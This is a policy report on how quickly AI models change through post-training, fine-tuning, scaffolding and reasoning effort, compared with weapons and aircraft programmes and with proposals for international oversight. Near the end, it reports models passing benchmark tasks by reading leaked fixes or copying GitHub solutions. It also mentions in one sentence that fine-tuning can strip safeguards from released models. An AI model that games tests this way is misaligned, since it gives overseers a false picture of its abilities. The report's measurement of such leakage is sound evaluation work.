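# How fast AI can change through software alone, and what that means for international oversight

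## What does it mean that AI can change at the speed of software?

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, an AI model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Updates of this sort have become routine. The default model for people who use ChatGPT without paying changed at least three times in about five months of 2026. It moved to GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade*, 2026), to GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026), and to GPT-6 Luna from 8 October (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*). By then OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

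Weapons, aircraft and medicines change more slowly than AI because people must design, test, manufacture and deliver each new version. The agencies that supervise those products developed around that pace, and writers on AI policy often conclude from this contrast that similar agencies could not keep up with AI. Whether those writers are right depends on what exactly changes when an AI product changes, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

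### What an AI product consists of

An AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights or more. The model behind a chatbot takes a stretch of text and computes which fragment is likely to come next, and it produces an answer by repeating that step many times. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model.

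Training sets the model's weights, which start as random values. A program feeds the model text, compares the model's guess at each next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The main training run of a leading model repeats this over trillions of fragments and uses an enormous amount of compute, meaning both the calculation and the chips that do it.

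Post-training is further training after the main run, and it shapes how the model behaves and what it is good at. OpenAI describes its own procedure in two steps. Engineers first train the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-rated responses more likely. The mix of signals strongly affects how the model behaves. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, each involving new post-training.

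Fine-tuning is extra training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of data. The first step of OpenAI's procedure is one form of it. Outsiders can also fine-tune a finished model, for example on a law firm's old contracts.

Scaffolding is the software around the model, including the standing instructions that precede every conversation, tools such as web search, memory of earlier chats, and settings for how long the model works on a question. Changing the scaffolding can change what the product does without changing the model's weights. OpenAI altered GPT-4o's behaviour late one Sunday night in April 2025 by editing its standing instructions. In another example, 9to5Mac reported that a feature in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, lets the model GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier material that no longer fits into the text it can process at once.

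Most users never hold a model's weights. They use an app, or another company's product that reaches the model through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model on its provider's computers. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026) gave programmers the name gpt-6.1-terra, which a program puts in its request to get an answer from OpenAI's machines. The provider can change the model behind a name while keeping the name, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026.

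An open-weight model is one that its developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot update or withdraw the copies already on other people's computers.

### Three claims in one phrase

"AI changes at the speed of software" packs together three statements, and each could be true or false on its own:

- Abilities can change without new hardware.
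- The change can reach users within days.
- Oversight designed for slower products therefore fails.

Training always requires chips, so the statement about hardware means only that a developer need not build or buy new hardware for each gain. Researchers can test it by keeping the chips fixed and measuring a model before and after new post-training, fine-tuning or better scaffolding. If sizeable gains show up on tasks that matter, the statement holds. If most of the large jumps come from bigger main runs in newly built data centres, it holds only for modest changes, and a supervisor who monitored construction would miss relatively little.

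Delivery is easier to check, because it can mostly be measured from dates. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's main chat to GPT-6 worldwide, starting with paying users and extending to everyone else from the next day. The release notes don't include an end date for that rollout, so the GPT-4o case is still the firmer evidence that a full replacement can take about a day. A developer can also choose to go slower. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities, so it released the model to a limited set of organisations first. But it planned to extend access to all paying users "over the coming days", so even the slower release of a model with that rating was meant to take only days.

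The statement about oversight carries the most weight in policy, and the word "therefore" does a lot of work in it. Suppose abilities do change without new hardware and do reach users in days. An agency might then examine a version that has gone out of service by the time its report appears. It might examine the weights and miss a change in the scaffolding, or never learn that anything changed. Whether any of this happens depends on what the agency looks at, how often, and what developers have to tell it. Speed can also help a supervisor. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update in around 24 hours, and no aircraft maker could pull a faulty part from every plane that quickly. (This advantage disappears with open-weight models, since nobody can recall a download.)

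### The agencies that proposals borrow from

Much of the published debate about oversight concerns an international agency for AI, with two existing bodies as templates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Its inspectors visit civil power plants and research reactors to check that states without nuclear weapons are not moving nuclear material into military programmes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil air travel, grew out of a 1944 treaty. Its member states agree on common technical standards. National authorities, not ICAO, certify aircraft and license pilots, and ICAO audits how well each state does that job.

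### Who has made the argument, and in what form

By mid-2023, UN secretary-general António Guterres and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had both proposed an AI agency along the lines of the IAEA. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) replied that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI. Yasmin Afina is a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, and Patricia Lewis is a former research director of Chatham House, the London think tank that published the piece. They note that a state cannot make nuclear weapons without particular materials in particular forms, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials have measurable signatures, so routine inspections can expose a secret programme from tiny traces. They describe AI as "essentially software-based and general-purpose" and argue that its intangible nature would make it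 difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open-source AI grows.

This reasoning does not depend on how quickly companies release models, and speed comes up only in the remedies. Afina and Lewis favor the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, partly because its members revise its rules on a regular schedule, which they think suits a fast-moving technology. They also suggest something similar to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. The two suggestions are a little hard to reconcile, since a new drug usually takes years to approve. They also briefly acknowledge that training an AI model can take heavy investment and supercomputers. Supercomputers are physical objects, which leaves open whether inspectors could monitor them when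 they cannot monitor the software.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear model because of differences in excludability, which is how far anyone can restrict access to a resource. Plutonium and enriched uranium are highly excludable. The closest equivalent in AI is compute, and the commentators accept that its supply chain is narrow. Nvidia dominates chip design, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But they doubt that this is enough to restrict access. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China, expect that Chinese firms could in time make comparable chips, and add that better algorithms and model designs can raise performance dramatically. Of the arguments against the nuclear model, this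 last one is closest to the claim that AI abilities can change without new hardware, but the commentary doesn't measure the effect.

The smuggling shows that the controls leak. But it also suggests that clever methods are not a good substitute for the chips, since people took legal risks to get them.

The commentary also argues that the strategic value of AI is a matter of degree. Acquiring even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. This makes inspection difficult. An IAEA inspector looks for a known material going where it should not, but an AI inspector would have to decide how much improvement between two visits is too much, with no natural threshold. As models for oversight, the commentary recommends bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the FDA, ICAO and the ITU.

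Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, partly accept the nuclear comparison. They point out that a nuclear explosion and a large language model both depend on finite physical inputs. Few actors have the compute to build advanced models, and the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply, so governments can influence who builds them. But models are much harder to contain once they are built. Helping another country start a nuclear programme means moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, which intelligence agencies notice. Once a developer openly releases a model, very little can stop its spread, and people can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it on dangerous data. On their account, controlling hardware works until a model is released, but mostly stops working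 after that.

Klyman and Piliero propose rules about conduct. One precedent they give is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrains how the two navies behave near each other but does not limit the ships themselves. They think this makes the agreement more durable as technology evolves. Rules about conduct are a fairly good answer to the worry about oversight, because a rule that does not describe the product cannot go out of date when the product changes. Klyman and Piliero would also adapt the agreement's duty to give notice, so that states report dangerous AI incidents and the start of large training runs. Reporting large training runs would reveal a new main run but miss most of the changes that post-training, fine-tuning and scaffolding can make.

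In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Two common criticisms are that diffuse, rapidly evolving software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. Hatz reports these judgements without testing them.

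Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences. She says nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also provides warnings, such as the failed Baruch Plan of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in American dominance. These are better reasons to study nuclear history than to use the IAEA as a template, and Hatz counts even the finding that a nuclear policy would not transfer as a useful lesson. She also reports a more hopeful 2023 analysis by Baker, who concluded that the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty might shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has handled before, if the effort concentrates on things like chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

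Much of this writing treats two problems as one, though they call for different remedies. Intangible products are hard to contain, and assessments of fast-changing products soon go out of date. The formula for a nerve agent is intangible but never changes. ChatGPT changes every few weeks, but its weights sit on computers that its provider controls, where an inspector with the right of access could find them. Open-weight models raise both problems. Rapid change can also shorten what nuclear specialists call breakout time, the time between deciding to break a rule and having the forbidden capability, because a developer with less to build can finish sooner and inspectors get less warning.

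This argument has two main counterpoints. First, chips and data centres take years to build, so if the largest gains in ability depend on them, the pace of construction partly sets the pace of AI progress. Second, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), people and organisations take years to work a new tool into what they do. A model can therefore be available everywhere within days but affect the world slowly.

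## Why did new weapons and aircraft take years to reach use?

New weapons and aircraft were slow to reach use partly because they are physical objects, which is the reason people usually assume when they contrast them with AI. Parts have to be machined, and a factory can only make so many in a month. But a lot of the time went on other work, such as proving that a design was safe, and some of the slowest recent cases are software.

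The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 75 of the Pentagon's largest established weapons programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Of these, 43 had reached first fielding, the point at which some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. They took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from the start of the programme. Another 17 had not reached it yet and were expected to take an average of 149 months. GAO thinks the expected average will rise because it leaves out six programmes, most of them badly delayed, that have no new date. These programmes are for some of the most expensive things the United States buys, such as submarines and aircraft carriers, so the averages probably overstate the wait for something small.

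### The steps from design to use

Engineers design a new weapon or aircraft, build prototypes and test them until the remaining faults are tolerable. The armed service that ordered a weapon then decides whether to accept it, while a regulator decides for an airliner. A factory then makes the product in quantity, pilots or soldiers train on it, and the first units or airlines put it into service.

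The steps often overlap. The United States started producing the F-35 fighter in 2006 but finished the original development programme only in March 2024, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). The overlap gets aircraft to users sooner, but programme officials told GAO that it largely explains why the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has had to ask permission to deliver jets that depart from the contract's specifications. GAO counted 830 distinct departures, of which 475 were still open in March 2025.

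Airliners go through a more uniform process. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, describes seven phases in *How it Works* (2026). After the application, the agency and the manufacturer settle which rules apply to the design and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. Inspectors check the factory, and the manufacturer runs ground and flight tests on aircraft it has built. At the end, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory.

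A new type of aircraft takes five to nine years to certify and a modified one typically takes three to five, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*. Certifying the 737 MAX, a modified version of an older Boeing airliner, took from January 2012 to March 2017. These periods begin at the application, so they include much of the testing and probably some of the design.

Certification rules account for part of this time, and the FAA thinks it can reduce that part. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that the agency wants to rewrite its standards so that manufacturers need fewer exemptions and special conditions. The agency says this will not reduce safety. But simpler rules would not fix technical problems such as those the article describes with the engine de-icing systems on two long-delayed versions of the 737 MAX.

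### Sixteen years to modify a bomb

The program to build the B61-12 nuclear bomb took about 16 years, even though much of the bomb already existed. The B61 family has been in service for more than 50 years, according to NNSA (2025), the US agency that makes and maintains nuclear warheads. For the latest version, the agency took warheads out of older bombs and put them into new housings. This cost about $9 billion, according to an agency report cited in Breaking Defense's *US completes $9B B61-12 nuclear warhead upgrade* (2025). ExecutiveGov's *NNSA Concludes B61-12 Bomb Life Extension Program* dates the start to 2008, and the agency finished the last bomb on 18 December 2024. Breaking Defense puts the total at 17 years.

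The first bomb was ready on 23 November 2021. NNSA said at the time that this followed more than nine years of design, development, qualification (proving that each part will do its job) and component production. That leaves roughly four years at the beginning, presumably spent on studies and funding decisions, and three years of production at the end.

The most obviously physical step took about a fifth of the total time. It is harder to tell how much of the nine years in the middle was physical work. Making components is physical, but qualification time depends a lot on how much proof the agency requires, and it reasonably requires a lot for a nuclear weapon.

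### A software remedy that took 20 months

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes, and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. Bloomberg called this the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020). Both crashes involved a faulty automated flight control system, and the main remedy was new software. According to Flying magazine, the aircraft also needed maintenance work, and pilots needed new training, before it could return to service.

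Boeing had proposed a fix by spring 2019, when a panel of outside experts reviewed its planned changes to the system, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Boeing later submitted a different software architecture, in which two flight control computers work simultaneously. The FAA finished its initial tests of how this design copes with failures in November 2019 and the final evaluation on 13 August 2020. It also audited how Boeing had developed the software, from June to 14 September 2020.

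The parts that needed pilots took less than a month in total. Airline crews spent a week on workload tests in December 2019, and the certification flights took a week in late June and early July 2020. Aviation authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union then met for nine days to evaluate the proposed training, and the FAA administrator spent two days training and flying.

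Much of the final stage was procedural. One public comment period closed on 21 September and another on 2 November. Boeing submitted its final design documents on 16 October, and the FAA approved the design on 17 November.

Manufacturing explains almost none of these 20 months. It is less clear how much of the delay came from Boeing's work on the software and how much from the FAA's checking, since the two overlapped. A less strict regulator might have shortened the delay by a few months or by more than a year. An AI company with a similar fix ready in spring 2019 could have released it that week. But the FAA's work with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels also identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the accidents.

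### A new bomb in two weeks

Physical products can change quickly when people want them badly enough. The GBU-28 is a guided bomb that the US Air Force built during the 1991 Gulf War to destroy deeply buried bunkers. According to Air Power Australia's *GBU 28*, the design got the go-ahead on 13 February and an aircraft dropped the first one on a target on 27 February. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives 28 days for development and deployment, probably because it counts from an earlier date.

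According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Air Force received two units on 16 and 17 February and flew the first test of the guidance software and fins on the 20th, two days before it signed the contract. In a sled test on 26 February, a bomb penetrated more than 20 feet of concrete. The first two operational bombs arrived in the war zone the next day.

The Air Force dropped only two GBU-28s in the war, and one of them hit its precise aimpoint. Two weeks was enough to make a handful of bombs for one urgent purpose with very little testing, though not necessarily enough to equip a whole fleet. The materials themselves therefore don't make it take a decade to get from a design to a first working weapon, at least for a fairly simple one.

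Drones in Ukraine are a more recent example of hardware changing during a war. Dumbacher (2025) notes in *The Path of Most Resistance* that by November 2025 fibre-optic cable lay across whole fields of the battlefield. The cable connects a small drone to its pilot, so jamming the radio signal no longer works. Dumbacher mentions this in passing, as an example of how adversaries respond to a new technology, and gives no dates for either army's adoption of it, so it is weaker evidence about speed than the GBU-28.

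The Pentagon has also tried to go faster in peacetime, through a procurement route with relaxed rules for programmes it intends to complete within five years. This helps most when the technology already works. The F-15EX fighter entered the route with working critical technologies and reached full-rate production within the five years. But GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and many of these struggled to produce anything the forces could use.

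### Weapons software that arrived late

If matter were the main cause of delay, software for weapons should arrive quickly. The F-35 is a well-documented case where it didn't.

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a set of new processors, memory and cockpit displays for the F-35, and the software that runs them. The Pentagon first expected it in April 2023. Software problems then led it to pause deliveries of new jets for a year (Defense One, 2025). To resume deliveries, the programme accepted a cut-down version of the software. That version disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 jets that were not capable of combat, which the services were using for training.

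The share of time that jets across the F-35 fleet could perform all their missions fell to 25% in fiscal 2025, and Air Force officials blamed part of that year's drop in readiness on new jets waiting for software (Marine Corps Times, *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*, 2026). In June 2026 the programme's chief told senators that modernization was still years behind schedule (Scanlon, *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system*, 2026).

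TR-3 is an imperfect test of whether software is slow, because GAO traced its delay to an immature processor design and an unfinished sensor system as well as to unstable software. A better test is 30R08, a software version for older F-35s whose computers were already in service. DOT&E reports that the two previous versions each took 13 months from the first test flight to release. Test pilots first flew 30R08 in December 2021, and the programme planned to release it in March 2023, but it was still not out more than 45 months after that first flight. The developers had planned three iterations and needed at least 13. In fiscal 2025 testers wrote 17 reports of faults in it, many of them in functions that had worked in earlier versions.

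The main cause of this delay seems to have been that the software didn't work well enough. Manufacturing didn't hold it up, but testing faced a physical constraint, since testers had to fly the software and had too few suitably equipped aircraft, partly because money and contracts came late. An AI developer's software can also fall short, but the developer can often release it anyway and correct it later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

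Some delay also comes from how the Pentagon buys things. It usually fixes requirements years in advance, and GAO warns that programmes then risk delivering something obsolete. In a separate report from June 2026, GAO argued that the Pentagon structures programmes to "fail slow". It said officials hurry to commit money so that another programme doesn't get it, and often measure success by how much they have spent. The replacement control system for GPS satellites may be the worst case. In late 2025, after more than 13 years and $7 billion, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had found in 2019 that the developers weren't taking in feedback from users and that unaddressed problems were piling up.

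### Which steps an AI model skips

GAO's averages cover whole programmes, so the durations below for single steps mostly come from individual cases. These durations overlap, so they can't be added up to a total.

| Step | Duration for a physical product or its software | The same step for an AI model that its provider runs |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | More than nine years for the B61-12, including components | Kept: training and post-training |
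| Prototype | Three or four days for the GBU-28, in wartime | Skipped: the trained model is already the product |
| Test | 13 months for two F-35 software versions, over 45 for the next | Kept, but the developer mostly decides how long it lasts |
| Certification or acceptance | Five to nine years for a new airliner type, three to five for a modified one | Skipped, unless a law requires approval before release |
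| Production | About three years for the B61-12 | Skipped: the provider copies a file onto computers it already has |
| Training of users | Nine days of trials and eight more weeks of review for 737 MAX pilot training | Mostly skipped at release, though learning to use the model well takes longer |
| Fielding | F-35s arrived 238 days late on average in 2024, according to GAO | Nearly skipped: about a day for the GPT-4o update |

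New weapons and aircraft take longer to produce and deliver than new AI models mostly because each unit has to be physically built. Every bomb needs its own housing and every jet its own airframe, whereas an AI provider can serve a new model to all its users from the chips that ran the old one. Data centres take years to build, but that happens before the model is released. No procurement reform would remove an aircraft maker's need to build each plane.

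Testing and approval, not manufacturing, delayed the 737 MAX and 30R08. The B61-12 spent about three of its 16 years in production. The F-15EX got past first fielding in less than half the usual 11 years, although it is a new version of an old aircraft. These few cases aren't a proper sample, but they suggest that physical production accounts for less than half of the delay in a typical long programme. The rest comes from rules, bad incentives and the inherent difficulty of getting a complicated machine to work.

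The speed of AI releases therefore depends partly on the law. If a government required OpenAI to prove as much about each update as Boeing had to prove about its flight control software, updates to ChatGPT would probably take months, even though the weights would be as easy to copy as before. Armed forces may face similar delays when they adopt AI, even without any new law. Dumbacher argues that AI has a military effect only once somebody integrates it with hardware or infrastructure. A model that controls part of a fighter would have to go through the same test programme that has held up 30R08.

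## What can change an AI model's abilities without new hardware?

An AI developer can change what a model does in at least six ways without buying new chips. These range from a process that takes months and occupies thousands of chips to a setting that a user can change with each request.

### Six ways to change a model

A new main training run starts again from random weights, and the resulting model usually gets a new name. The developer can use chips it already owns or rents, but those chips can't serve users or run other experiments in the meantime. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) report in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, took 50 days to train on 6,144 chips. Few organisations can afford this. A new model can be better without being bigger. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report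 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash roughly matched the older V4-Pro straight after the main run, with a third as many weights.

DeepSeek began post-training with the same two steps as OpenAI. In the second, reinforcement learning, it gave V4.1-Flash practice tasks on a huge number of simulated computers. Finally, it trained the model to imitate more than 40 other models with different strengths. DeepSeek says it used no new algorithm in any step, only more and better practice material.

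Post-training requires the model's weights and a lot of chips. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which suggests that a round of post-training takes weeks or months. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. Post-training's share of training compute has probably grown since. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o through that model's updates, but released the reasoning model that probably came from it under a new name, o1.

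Fine-tuning can take much less compute than a model's main training run. In 2021, OpenAI researchers recorded about 6,200 demonstrations of people using a web browser to answer questions and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.01% of the compute of GPT-3's main run. Fine-tuning Orca, a small model that learned from the explanations of larger ones, took 20 chips about 200 hours. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it in similar ways, and people publish many of the resulting models, usually under new names.

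Programmers can change what a model can do without changing its weights by changing its scaffold, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. In a typical scaffold for programming, the software sends the task to the model, which replies with a command, such as one that runs a test. The software runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the work is done or the budget runs out. A programmer can change the tools, what the software keeps in memory, or whether several copies of the model check each other's work. Anyone with API access can write a scaffold, but tuning one takes time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolds for two models. Models can now do some of this work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds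 built by stronger models produced large gains for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Changing a model's instructions takes minutes. A model generates each piece of text from all the text before it, so one new sentence in its standing instructions can affect every answer. Adding solved examples to the text can help more than using a larger model. On one set of language tests, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights and a few examples beat one with 175 billion weights and no examples.

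Letting a model reason for longer is an even quicker way to change its abilities. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a longer draft gives them more chances to try another approach or catch a mistake. In DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a number from 1 to 100 in the instruction text controls how long the model reasons. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek penalized long reasoning less when the number was higher, so the model learned to write more at higher numbers. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a developer spreads the cost of training over every later question, but longer reasoning costs extra each time.

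The figures in the table come from a few cases and vary a lot between developers.

| Change | Who can make it | Time | Compute | Does the model's name change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New main run | A few well-funded developers | Months, including 50 days of training for PaLM | 7.4 million chip-hours for PaLM | Usually |
| Post-training | The developer, or anyone with open weights and many chips | Weeks to months | Under 20% extra for early reasoning models, probably more now | Sometimes |
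| Fine-tuning | The developer, anyone with open weights, and some API customers | Days to weeks | Typically under 1% of the main run | Usually for outsiders' versions |
| New scaffolding | The provider or anyone with API access | Weeks to build, minutes to switch | No training, but use per task can differ 40-fold | No |
| Changed instruction text | The provider, or a customer within its own product | Minutes | Almost none, unless the text is long | No |
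| Longer reasoning | The provider or the user | Seconds | No training, but about 2.5 times as much output in DeepSeek's tests | No |

### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since ten more points on a maths exam may represent much more progress than ten more on a vocabulary quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained with compute C, they estimate the compute C′ that it would have needed to reach the same score without the change. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the change raised the score on that test as much as using five times the compute in the main training run would have.

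"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" examined 14 changes, using results from other researchers' papers. It measured each gain as the multiple of training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most changes had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the main run's compute. Some changes made each answer about 100 times as expensive. The gains also depended heavily on the test. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools, had a gain above 20 on maths and factual questions but no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

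One of the 14 cases illustrates the calculation. Researchers had a model write many solutions to each maths problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best one. With a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right, the system solved 52% of the problems. A larger model, trained with roughly 200 times the compute, solved 72% with the same kind of verifier. Training the verifier on human judgements of every reasoning step instead raised the original system's score from 52% to about 60%.

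To convert those 8 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues assume that multiplying the compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Gaining 20 points took 200 times the compute, so gaining 8 would take 200^(8/20), or about 8 times. Better training for the verifier therefore helped about as much as making the main run eight times as large. It used about 0.001% of the main run's compute, but it also needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

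The answer depends on that rough figure of 200. If the true ratio were 100, the gain would be about 6, and if it were 400, about 11. The method becomes much less reliable when the gain is larger than the gap between the two reference models. A scaffold called LATS, which explores several lines of attack on a problem, improved the score by 39 points, while the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only 15 points. GPT-4 probably had about ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, so the formula gives 10^(39/15), or about 400, which Davidson and colleagues call very uncertain. For one maths test it gives 1.2 million, and they think their highest estimates are implausible.

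A figure can also be high because extra training compute barely helps on the chosen test, so that any improvement converts into a very large multiple. Researchers who publish a new technique have some incentive to choose tests on which it does well. So the broad finding, that cheap changes are often worth several times the training compute on particular tasks, deserves more trust than any single number.

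Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate, the main successor, fits an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line to the scores and training compute of a family of models, because scores flatten out near the top of a test. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 scored as well as a GPT-4o trained with about nine times the compute would have. Across several models and tests, the gains were equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. A comparison of two of Anthropic's Claude models suggested that roughly half of the gain came from extra training and half from thinking for longer at run time. That split assumes that the newer Claude was the older one with more post-training, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible but can't confirm.

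The gain from a better training method can change with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function, f(C), where the better method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the older method's result at compute C. A gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one, which complicates estimates of how fast methods improve each year.

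### Experiments that change only the reasoning effort

DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash at different effort settings without changing its weights. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's score from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Most of the improvement came by a setting of 60 to 80. DeepSeek's API offers only 50, 75 and 100, so its customers can gain less than the full eight points by raising the setting.

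Other experiments found less regular gains. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). At higher reasoning effort, models often solved more tasks overall but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol was moved from "high" to "extra high" effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. This drop is not good evidence that more reasoning does harm, because each task was run only once per setting, and a separate check with repeated runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. The extra cost is much clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

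Some of the apparent gain came from the model finding the answers. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, another software engineering test, the files supplied with a task could contain the history of later changes, including the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

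Extra reasoning seems to help most when a model goes from very little to a moderate amount. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a particle physics analysis, with three runs at each of four effort levels. No low-effort run reached more than 11% of the score of an expert's analysis. The averages at medium, high and maximum effort were 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three runs at the default setting ranged from 8% to 89%, so the results can't reliably rank those three levels. In an earlier comparison of Claude models and OpenAI's o4-mini, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found no improvement from higher effort in 21 of 36 cases. Extra reasoning also stops helping when a problem is too hard for the model, according to *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025).

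### Experiments that change only the scaffolding

Starace tested five models on the same 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files, using three scaffolds with each model. On the harder questions, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as wrong answers. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 4 to 6 points. Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from scaffolding on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on it. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

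Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold (also called a harness) and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). METR found no such advantage when it measured the same model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Code beat a very simple scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce. OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5% of resamples.

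Leaked answers may account for some of the Claude Code advantage, though nobody seems to have checked this for Opus 4.5. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model had copied solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. The model still solved only 237 of those tasks when they blocked GitHub. They repaired or removed 480 of the test's 731 tasks.

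Several other studies found that the choice of scaffold affects the cost of running a model much more than its score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Each model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and most of these differences could be due to chance, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Dan and colleagues report the same pattern for open-weight models, and *BankerToolBench* (2026) found it in investment-banking work. V4.1-Flash's score on DeepSWE ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% across eight scaffold configurations.

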